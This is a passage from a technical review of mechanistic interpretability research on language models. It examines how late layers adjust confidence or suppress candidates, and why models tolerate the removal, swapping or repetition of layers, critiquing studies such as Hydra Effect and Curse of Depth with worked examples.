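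An intervention would then have to show that the groups of heads do different jobs. Blocking the local heads' attention to the previous five tokens should prevent the model from joining "po" and "or" but have little effect on the neurons that respond to the wider text. Blocking the broad heads' attention to everything further away should disrupt those neurons but have little effect on the joining.

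## What the last layers do

The last layers of a model could do any of three jobs. They could remove wrong candidates, which would change the ranking of the tokens. They could adjust the model's confidence, which would flatten or sharpen the probability distribution without changing the ranking. Or they could convert a finished prediction into a form that the unembedding can decode, which would change neither the ranking nor the confidence.

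Suppose that late in the model the candidates for the next token after "The Eiffel Tower is in" are "Paris", "the" and "a", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens if later layers change these scores.

| Change | Scores | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 nats |
| Double all scores | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 nats |
| Lower "the" by 2 | 2, −1, 0 | 0.84, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.52 nats |
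| Lower "Paris" by 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.98 nats |

Falling entropy doesn't show that a model has discarded candidates, because doubling the scores nearly halves the entropy without removing any. Suppressing a candidate can also raise entropy, if that candidate had the highest score. Even a change that only converts the scores into a form the unembedding can decode can look like sharpening through the logit lens. If an earlier layer holds the same three scores in directions that the unembedding can't decode, the lens gives each token a third of the probability, with an entropy of 1.10 nats. After the conversion, the entropy reading falls to 0.83 nats, although the prediction hasn't changed.

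The fall in lens entropy that Lad and colleagues report is therefore compatible with all three jobs. When they repeated late layers, the entropy of the model's actual output fell too. This is evidence that late layers do more than conversion, but it doesn't distinguish removal from a change in confidence. More specific evidence comes from individual neurons and attention heads.

### Entropy neurons

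*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how some neurons in the last layer change the model's confidence with little effect on the ranking of tokens. These entropy neurons have large output weights, but they write to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

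The neurons work through the final normalisation. If a neuron adds a vector $u$ that is at right angles to the stream $h$ and that the unembedding ignores, the new scores are approximately

$$z' \approx \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+\|u\|^2}}\; z$$

The longer $u$ is, the more the normalisation shrinks everything else. If $u$ is as long as $h$, all scores shrink by a factor of 1.41. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.41, 0.71 and 0, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.95 nats.

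To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the activations of single neurons at their average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the ablation while holding the scale of the final normalisation constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

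One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, located in the last layer, makes the model less confident, which is the opposite of sharpening. This slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron lowers confidence in repeated text, for example, where the model can copy what came before. Researchers showed the model the same 100 tokens twice and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average during the repetition. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70 percent.

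In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced each normalisation in the GPT-2 models with division by a constant, fine-tuning the models as they went. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if they work through normalisation. On filtered text, the loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only about 0.03, so the model can predict ordinary text without these neurons, although other components may have learned to do the same job during fine-tuning.

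On unfiltered text, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, but the median hardly changed. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. Losing a mechanism that limits confidence could cause this, but those sequences also contained tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning data, which might explain the failure just as well.

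Entropy neurons do have some effect on the ranking. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models statements that contradict what the models learned in training, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", followed by the same sentence without its last word. Phi-1.5 normally completed the sentence with "English", but answered "Japanese" when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activation.

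Such switches were rare. Of the prompts that Phi-1.5 had answered from its training, 0.4 percent switched to the answer in the text, compared with 0.2 percent when the researchers ablated random neurons. Of the prompts on which it had given neither answer, 2.5 percent switched, compared with 0.3 percent with random ablation. For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports a shift of 6.2 percent. Llama's final normalisation adds no constant to the vector, so rescaling alone can't change which token scores highest, and at least in that model the neurons must also have a small direct effect on the scores of particular tokens.

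### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues found another way in which last-layer neurons regulate confidence. When a model has little idea what comes next, a safe prediction is the frequency of each token in its training text. In Pythia 410M, the less confident the model was, the closer its output came to these frequencies. Some neurons, which the researchers call token-frequency neurons, move the output along this line. They change the scores by a multiple $\beta$ of the centred log frequencies, which multiplies each token's probability by a power of its frequency $f(v)$, up to rescaling:

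$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\, f(v)^{\beta}$$

This can change the ranking. Suppose "the" and "a" are equally common and about 20 times as common as "Paris". The centred log frequencies of "Paris", "the" and "a" are then −2, 1 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, their scores change from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so "the" overtakes "Paris", and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats. A change of ranking therefore isn't enough to show that the layers were removing a wrong answer, because a mechanism for lowering confidence can also produce one.

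In an ablation similar to the one for entropy neurons, the researchers fixed five of these neurons at their average values. This changed the loss considerably, but much less when they also held the scores constant along the frequency direction.

Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron that lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones when its activation rises. This brings the output closer to the true token frequencies because, they explain, the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Lad and colleagues classified neurons by counting which tokens each one raises or lowers, but such a count would not have revealed this neuron's effect on confidence. It would also miss the main effect of entropy neurons, because it leaves out the final normalisation.

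A related effect appears when models recall facts. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) asked GPT-2 Small for the capitals of 15 countries in 15 wordings. The probability of the right capital rose until near the end of the model and then dropped sharply. Earlier research had missed the drop because it tracked the capital's rank, which can stay the same while its probability falls.

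Lv and colleagues traced the drop to two parts of the last layer. Most of its attention heads attend to the first position and promote common tokens such as "and" and "a". The MLP moves the residual stream away from the answer and towards an average of all token vectors, weighted by frequency. When the researchers blocked attention to the first position and subtracted this shift from the MLP's output, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.5 to 25.9 percent.

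They call this a mechanism against overconfidence, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would otherwise have been overconfident. "The capital of France is" can continue in many ways, and the model often gave a higher probability to a word like "not". Its low probability for "Paris" may have been accurate. The drop was smaller when the prompt included examples showing that a city should follow, which fits this explanation.

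### Copy suppression

Attention heads can lower the score of a particular candidate for the next word. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repetition of "love". Because the model is about to predict "love", the head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

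Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 96 percent of the vocabulary, a vector that predicts a token attends more strongly to that token than to any other. For 85 percent, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. An ablation that removed everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 77 percent of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence on ordinary web text.

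In 80 percent of a sample of texts where removing the head most harmed the model's predictions, the head was suppressing a copied token. The head is therefore an example of late layers removing candidates, and this suppression corrects mistakes.

Copy suppression is also good evidence that a late component depends on an intermediate prediction, which lens readings alone can't show. McDougall and colleagues tested this with sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands something to someone, so the next word should be "John". Three heads normally copy "John" to the output, and two later heads partly suppress it. When they ablated the copying heads, the suppression weakened because there was less to suppress. This weaker suppression accounted for 39 percent of the later heads' compensation for the ablation.

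These heads also develop in an order that fits the same dependence. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a model with 160 million parameters through training and measured both kinds of head with the same intervention. Copying heads had a reliable effect by step 1,800, but suppressing heads had one only by step 6,000.

Copy suppression can make a model look more or less confident, depending on whether the copied token was the top prediction. It works only on tokens that have already appeared in the text, so it can't remove "London" as a wrong candidate after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

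### Calibration across layers

Whether a change in confidence is an improvement depends on how often the model is right. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured this at each layer with the expected calibration error, which groups a model's answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

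Here $B_m$ is a group of answers and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model is 90 percent confident in all its answers and 60 percent of them are right, the error is 0.3.

When answers to MMLU questions were read from each layer of Phi-2 with the logit lens, accuracy stayed near chance until layer 22 of 32 and levelled off at about layer 26. The calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, as the answers became overconfident, and then fell over the last three layers. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed similar trends.

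This pattern is hard to reconcile with a last stage that only sharpens predictions. But the layers before layer 28 made the readings more confident, so sharpening may be part of the process. The pattern was clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose more gradually, which made it hard to tell better answers from better calibration.

The model never outputs the overconfident distribution that the logit lens produces at layer 28, and the lens may give the wrong confidence if the last layers also change the format of the vectors. A tuned lens would not solve this problem, because it is trained to match the final output, so it can learn to reduce confidence by a typical amount and hide a real change made by the last layers.

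Joshi and colleagues also intervened on the residual stream of Phi-2. They averaged the directions in which it moves over the last three layers, and added a little of this average to it. The calibration error fell and accuracy stayed the same, even on datasets that they had not used to find the direction. However, the direction did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2. The result shows that Phi-2's confidence can change without a change in its accuracy, but not that the model normally uses this direction to correct itself.

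Their test of the directions that the unembedding nearly ignores is less informative. They deleted the weakest 5 to 15 percent of the unembedding's directions and found only small, inconsistent changes in calibration. But entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, which comes before the unembedding, so after the deletion these neurons would still increase the norm of the residual stream and shrink the scores. Testing the neurons' role would require removing these directions from the stream before the final normalisation.

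Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, seem to find the opposite in the late layers. They tracked the margin between the two highest token scores across layers, using factual answers that a model gave with at least 95 percent confidence. In Mistral 7B, the margin stayed below about 0.3 through the first 85 percent of the layers, then rose above 4 within three layers. A margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the next. The margin followed much the same course whether the answer was right or wrong.

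The researchers selected answers that ended with high confidence, so the margin had to become large at some layer. They found that it does so late. This doesn't contradict Joshi and colleagues, who averaged over all answers, including uncertain ones. Late layers could raise confidence strongly on some questions and reduce it on others, or raise it too far and then partly lower it again.

Whatever correction takes place isn't always enough. On 22,267 factual questions, five models each made 38 to 104 errors with at least 95 percent confidence before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their post-trained versions each made 560 to 2,061 such errors, 10 to 35 times as many.

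*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain the difference in confidence before and after post-training. It found largely the same neurons with very similar weights in both cases, and concluded that they can't explain the difference. That conclusion is too strong, because the study compared the neurons' weights, not their activations. The same neurons could be less active after post-training if their inputs from earlier layers change.

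### When the suppressed answer is right

Late suppression may also remove correct answers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3, equally often, and most models did little better than guessing. Yet linear probes at the word's last token predicted the correct count with over 80 percent accuracy at most layers. The probes worked on words outside their training data, and also when the model answered incorrectly.

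The researchers then used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Activation patching in Qwen also found an attention head in the last layer that worked against the correct answer.

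Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The probes show that the information is available at the word, but they were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Some of the information may therefore never reach that position in a usable form.

The widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap would also widen if the last layers only increased confidence. Suppose the wrong answer's score is 0.5 higher than the right answer's, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The gap between the two answers' probabilities is then 24 percentage points. Doubling both scores widens it to 46 points without changing which answer is ahead.

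The measurements also cover only wrong answers. Qwen nearly always answers "1", so its last layers may favour "1" whatever the correct count is. If so, the same components would help on words where 1 is correct. Measuring the gap on those words too, and ablating the components, could test this. Ablation should raise accuracy well above chance if the models had computed the right count and the last layers were suppressing it. If the layers only add a preference for "1", ablation might just change the model's guesses.

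Suppression of a correct answer doesn't seem to explain confident errors in general. Huang and colleagues trained probes on middle-layer vectors from factual questions that models had confidently answered wrong, and found no sign that the vectors still contained the right answer.

### An experiment to separate the three jobs

To separate conversion, confidence and removal, one could replace everything after about 90 percent of depth with a fixed linear map, followed by the usual normalisation and unembedding. A tuned lens already provides such a map. Because the map is the same for every text, it can change the format of the vectors but can't lower the score of "love" just because "love" appeared earlier. On texts not used to train the map, one would compare its token scores $\hat z$ with the intact model's scores $z$ at each position:

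$$z = \alpha \hat z + c + r$$

Here $\alpha$ is one factor for all tokens, $c$ is a constant that the softmax ignores, and $r$ is the remainder after fitting $\alpha$ and $c$. If the last layers only convert the prediction, $\alpha$ should be close to 1 and $r$ close to 0 everywhere. If they adjust confidence to the text, $\alpha$ should vary between positions while $r$ stays small. If they remove candidates, $r$ should be strongly negative for particular tokens. In the opening example, doubling the scores gives $\alpha = 2$ and no remainder, while lowering "the" gives $\alpha = 1$ and a remainder that is largest in magnitude for "the". A remainder that follows token frequency would point to token-frequency neurons rather than to layers removing a specific candidate.

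The map could still absorb any change that is the same for every text, such as a constant reduction in confidence or a fixed preference for "1", so one would also have to ablate the relevant components in the intact model and compare its scores before and after in the same way. Ablating entropy neurons should mainly change $\alpha$, and ablating a copy-suppression head should mainly change $r$ for the token it suppresses.

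## What it means that models survive the removal of layers

The four-stage account began with the finding that GPT-2 and Pythia models still predict the next token fairly well after losing almost any single layer. Lad and colleagues attribute this to overlap, with neighbouring layers contributing to the same result like voters. But a model could survive for other reasons. Later layers might make up for the missing one, the residual stream might have grown so long that no single layer changes it much, or training might have left many layers with little to do. These explanations make different predictions:

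| Explanation | Effect of a deletion on later layers | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in a stage vote | They add nearly the same as before | Swaps within a stage do little harm, and losses add up as more layers go |
| Later layers repair the damage | They change what they add, to compensate | The output loses less than the deleted layer contributed |
| The stream has outgrown the layers | They add nearly the same, because their input hardly changes | Limiting the growth makes deletions more harmful |
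| Training uses the layers poorly | They add nearly the same as before | Removing many layers costs little on any task |

Deletions and swaps can have different effects, as in a model with two layers and a single number $h$ as its residual stream. The stream starts at $h = 0$. If each layer always adds 1, the output is 2, and swapping the layers changes nothing. If the second layer instead adds 1 only after the first has acted, the output is still 2, but it falls to 1 when we swap the layers and to 0 when we delete the first. The second layer could also be a backup that adds 1 only if the first has not acted.

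| The second layer adds 1 | Intact | Swapped | First deleted | Second deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only after the first has acted | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only if the first has not acted | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When one layer is a backup for another, deleting either leaves the output unchanged, so a deletion test would suggest that neither matters. Swapping the two, however, changes the output. In the models that Lad and colleagues tested, swaps did less damage than deletions. A backup would produce the opposite result, but this one fits the other two cases.

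### Repair by later layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They first applied the unembedding to each attention output to measure its direct effect, which is how much it added to the score of the model's top token. Then they replaced the output with one from another prompt and measured how far the score fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information.

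When the researchers replaced the attention output of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more, while most others hardly changed. In the middle layers, such responses restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, can't be the cause, because DeepMind trained this model without it.

Some of this response is weaker suppression rather than repair in the ordinary sense. Certain late MLPs lower the score of the leading token, and they lower it less when attention promotes that token less. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component then lowers the score by only 0.3, although no other component has taken over its function. The copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 produce the same effect. At layer 23 of Chinchilla, weaker suppression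 accounted for nearly all of the response.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They found repair in several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

They also found repair where no later layer could have caused it. In Pythia, only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after a head in the last layer. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor $S$ by which the normalisation divides it falls to $S'$, and the remaining scores grow. The right token's score $z$ changes by

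$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the token has a score of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda put this effect at about 30 percent, which they give both as a share of the repair and as a share of the head's contribution. They treat the number as a rough indication.

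This rescaling restores none of the information that the head supplied, so it can't explain why damaged models still choose the right token.

MLP neurons do some of the remaining repair. A few neurons often do much of it at a given token, but they aren't always the same ones. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest at more than 16 percent of the tokens where repair was greatest, so a fixed set of backup neurons is unlikely.

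Rushing and Nanda suggest that repair could be a side effect of gradual refinement. If every layer reduces the remaining error in the prediction, later layers have more to correct when an earlier one is missing. In support, they describe heads that contribute less when their own output is already in their input. However, heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated text don't seem to have replacements, so gradual refinement probably describes only part of what a model does.

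Patrawala and colleagues found a more local dependence, between adjacent layers. In five of seven model families, the vector a layer adds has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the vector added by the layer before it, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. If the two vectors have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one.

To test whether a layer's addition depends directly on the previous layer's, the researchers scaled one layer's addition before the next layer received it. Doubling the addition strengthened the cancellation. Removing the addition could make the next layer add something similar to what was missing, especially early in the model. A deletion would then do less harm, because the next layer would have cancelled part of the missing contribution anyway and may replace another part. But this can't be the general explanation for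 robustness, because the researchers found no such cancellation in GPT-2, which also survives deletions.

### A stream too long for one layer to change

Most current language models use pre-norm, in which attention and MLPs work on a normalised copy of the residual stream but add their outputs to the original. The stream therefore tends to grow with depth, and additions of constant length make up a smaller and smaller share of it. By the argument in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), a layer that follows 64 independent additions of equal length would have to add a vector about eight times as long as each of them to overwrite the stream.

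Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth makes deep layers ineffective. If $f_l(h_l)$ is everything that layer $l$ adds, the stream after the layer responds to a small change in its input according to

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + \frac{\partial f_l(h_l)}{\partial h_l}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the change on unaltered, and the second term is the layer's response to that change. Normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation $\sigma_l$, so this response shrinks as the stream grows. In a trained Llama 2 7B, the researchers found that the derivative did approach the identity in deep layers.

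They also prove that the combined response of all layers stays below a fixed limit if the variance grows exponentially. For example, if each layer multiplies the response by at most $1 + 1/\sigma_l$, and $\sigma_l$ takes the values 2, 4, 8 and so on, the product never exceeds 2.4. But exponential growth is the fastest their analysis allows, and the variance in real models may grow more slowly.

A layer can matter to the output even if it responds weakly to changes in its input. In the two-layer example, a layer that always adds 1 doesn't respond to its input at all, yet it supplies half of the output. Growth of the stream may therefore explain why layers act like independent voters, rather than being a rival to that account. This would fit Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues found that late layers hardly affect one another but still matter for the output.

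To test their argument, Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models. Removing a deep layer usually made little difference to MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, which normalises the residual stream itself after each addition (post-norm), removing a deep layer did more harm than removing an early one. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation, and found the same contrast.

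If growth in variance makes deep layers matter less, limiting that growth should make them matter more. The researchers limited it by multiplying the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. In a 130-million-parameter model, this held the variance of the last layer's output to about 25, instead of up to 175, and removing deep layers then reduced accuracy more than it did without the scaling. In a billion-parameter model, the scaling improved perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7.

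Later work casts doubt on the proposed mechanism. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the same scaling and found no discernible gain on three measures of how much models use their depth. Interventions on late layers even had smaller effects on what followed in the scaled model than in the ordinary one. The scaling may therefore improve predictions for some other reason.

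*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared methods in models of up to 512 layers. When all methods used the same learning rate, models with this scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary pre-norm models kept improving until 256. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-norm makes deep layers nearly useless, since most language models have far fewer than 256 layers.

### Layers that training leaves underused

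Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the stream before and after it,

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|},$$

and removed the block with the smallest angle. They then fine-tuned the shortened model briefly to repair the join. Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing.

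| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy dropped |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

Researchers could remove up to about half of Llama 2 70B's layers before its MMLU score collapsed. But its scores on GSM8K maths problems and HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed any layers. Its loss on ordinary text, measured after fine-tuning, also rose steadily with the number of layers removed. The deep layers must therefore do something useful, even if multiple-choice exams hardly require it.

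Lad and colleagues saw little damage on HellaSwag, but they removed only one layer at a time. The voting explanation predicts that each removed layer does a little damage and that the damage adds up, which would explain both results. It doesn't explain why, without fine-tuning, the loss on text rose steeply at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. If layers voted independently, performance should decline more steadily. The steep rise suggests that after a large enough cut, later layers can no longer use the input they receive.

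Gromov and colleagues offer two interpretations of the MMLU result. Either training makes poor use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers hold the knowledge and the deeper ones do more complicated work, such as reasoning. The second fits the maths results better, but those results could also reflect the need for many correct steps in a row. If removing layers lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98 to 95 percent, the chance of getting 20 steps right falls from 67 to 36 percent.

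To check whether long answers were the problem, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed. But the intact model scored only about 43 percent this way, compared with 69 percent when it answered directly, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Mistakes in the written reasoning may also do less harm when the model only has to pick one of four answers.

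Whether deeper models use their layers less effectively depends on which models are compared. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers, and found that individual layers were less effective and more redundant in the deeper ones. But Hu and colleagues found that the share of effective layers stayed stable across Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and was no higher in related models trained to reason at length. The larger Qwen models are wider as well as deeper, which may explain why the results differ.

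Some middle layers appear to be necessary. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) replaced the weights of each layer in the 30-layer model SmolLM2-135M with the average of its neighbours' weights. Replacing layer 11's weights multiplied perplexity by more than 600, while replacing layer 17's barely changed it.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from one small model and ten test sentences. Averaging also differs from deletion, because the averaged layer still adds something to the residual stream, which may do more harm than adding nothing. The method can miss important layers too. When Wietrzykowski set the weights of two supposedly redundant layers to zero, perplexity rose from 23 to nearly a million.

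### Computation that needs several layers together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure how much layers depend on one another by inclusion–exclusion. For two layers, they take the result of running both, subtract the result of running each alone, and add back the input, which they have subtracted once too often. If $F_{12}(h)$ is the stream after both layers and $F_1(h)$ and $F_2(h)$ are the streams after one layer alone, the joint component is

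$$U_{12}(h) = F_{12}(h) - F_1(h) - F_2(h) + h = f_2\big(h+f_1(h)\big) - f_2(h).$$

This is the difference that the first layer makes to what the second adds. In the two-layer example, it is $2-1-1+0=0$ if each layer always adds 1, $2-1-0+0=1$ if the second acts only after the first, and $1-1-1+0=-1$ if the second is a backup that acts only when the first is removed. Kim and Lim use only the length of this vector, so their measure doesn't distinguish computation in several steps, where a layer builds on the previous one, from repair, where it compensates for the previous one's removal, or from cancellation.

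For three layers, the formula also removes everything any pair can produce, leaving only what requires all three. For six layers, it needs the results from all 64 combinations of those layers. The researchers divide the length of the joint component by the length of what the last layer in the set normally adds. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share.

The table shows their results for Pythia 410M, averaged over all sets of neighbouring layers. "After training" refers to their last checkpoint, at 64,000 steps. The last two columns show the factor by which perplexity rose when the researchers subtracted the joint component or a random vector of the same length.

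| Layers in the set | Joint component before training | After training | Joint component removed | Random vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 19.8 | 9.4 |

The joint component grew during training in all seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, for sets of every size. In Pythia 1.4B, the growth began only after about two billion tokens. So neighbouring layers learn to depend on one another, which is evidence against the view that a model's layers all vote independently.

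The rise from 0.02 to 0.98 is harder to interpret. Most of the 64 combinations leave out several layers, so the remaining layers receive input unlike anything in training. They may respond erratically to such input, and erratic responses don't cancel in the formula. Some of the joint component could therefore come from the test itself. Kim and Lim acknowledge that their method puts the model into artificial states.

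Removing the joint component did more damage than removing a random vector in all 35 combinations of model and set size, but the margin varied widely. For sets of three in Pythia 6.9B, perplexity rose to 809 times its normal value, compared with 2 times for the random vector. For sets of four in Amber 7B, the figures were 1.1 and 1.04. However, most random directions matter little to a model, while the joint component consists of things that layers write. A stricter control would remove an equally long part of what the last layer adds on its own. If that did as much damage, the joint component would be no more important than the rest.

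Pythia models tolerate the loss of almost any single layer, but removing several adjacent layers can severely damage their predictions. In Pythia 410M, removing layers 5 to 8 of 24 raised perplexity from 35 to almost 16,000, whereas removing layers 18 to 21 raised it to 156. During training, the model's strongest joint computation became concentrated in a band of early layers that starts after the first few.

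This pattern agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the first half depend on one another more than layers in the second half do. It fits less well with the idea that the layers of a feature-building stage each contribute independently.

Massive activations may explain part of the damage, since they appear in Pythia 410M at about the depth of this band. The joint component at the first token could contain much of the massive activation. If so, subtracting that component would disrupt the attention sinks, while subtracting a random vector might not. Repeating the deletions at every position except the first would test this.

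Kim and Lim also compared their measure with the similarity of layers' representations, which pruning methods often use to choose which layers to remove. Pairs of layers with more similar representations generally had weaker joint components. But similarity was a poor guide in Amber 7B. Removing the two neighbouring layers ranked safest by similarity raised perplexity from 11 to 56, while removing the two ranked riskiest raised it only to 27.

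### Searching for blocks by repeating them

Another test is to run a block of layers twice, instead of removing it, and see whether the model improves. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026), which builds on work by David Ng and on LLM Circuit Finder, both from the same year, reports that repeating the right three to five layers improves reasoning by 5 to 16 percent without any training. It also reports that moving the block by one layer removes the gain or makes the model worse. If so, these blocks are units with exact boundaries, which would be surprising in models that tolerate the swapping of adjacent layers so well.

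The search itself could produce such a pattern. A 40-layer model has about 110 possible blocks of three to five layers. Suppose repeating a block has no real benefit but changes whether 25 of 250 answers are right, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of 5 answers, or 2 percentage points. The best of 110 independent blocks would still seem to gain about 5 points, and its neighbours would usually do worse because it was selected as the best.

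Some of the tests were much smaller. Panuganti's reasoning scores move in steps of about 5.9 percentage points, which suggests a test of 17 questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, repeating one early block kept the score at 100 percent, while repeating a block five layers later gave 94.1 percent. The difference is probably a single question, though Panuganti takes it as confirmation of a precise boundary. These searches also moved the block five layers at a time, so they couldn't test the effect of moving it by one.

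CircuitProbe is meant to predict good blocks from activations alone, without a search. It gives high scores to early layers where the size of the changes to the stream becomes steady, and to late layers that make unusually large changes. A correct prediction made in advance would be better evidence than a block found by search. But Panuganti developed the scoring after examining where known blocks were, so agreement with those blocks is only weak confirmation.

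On a broader test of 250 questions, repeating a block raised the scores of four models with up to 3 billion parameters by 0.4 to 10 percentage points, but lowered the scores of two larger models by 1.6 and 5.6 points. One of the larger models, Mistral 7B, had gained 41 points on the small reasoning test. The broader test counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared in the output, so changes in wording may also have affected the scores.

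A better test of the boundaries would repeat the block at every position, choose the best position on one set of questions, and measure the gain on a separate, much larger set. If the boundaries are real, the chosen block should keep its advantage there, and blocks shifted by one layer in either direction should again show no gain. If the original gain came from the search, most of it should disappear.

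## Whether the boundaries are real and the same for every token

The dispute over layer boundaries goes back to BERT, a Google model that predicts masked words from the text on both sides of them. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that its layers follow the order of older language-processing software, which labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that this separation across layers "lacks conclusive empirical support".

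### An average layer for each task

Tenney and colleagues trained probes for eight labelling tasks. They gave each probe a weighted mix of all layers up to some layer $l$, and measured the gain in score $\Delta_l$ from adding layer $l$ to the mix. The "expected layer" of a task is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Delta_l}$$

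One measure is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly. It leaves out examples that the probe can label from the embeddings alone and those it never labels correctly. By this measure, parts of speech came first in the 24-layer BERT, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference.

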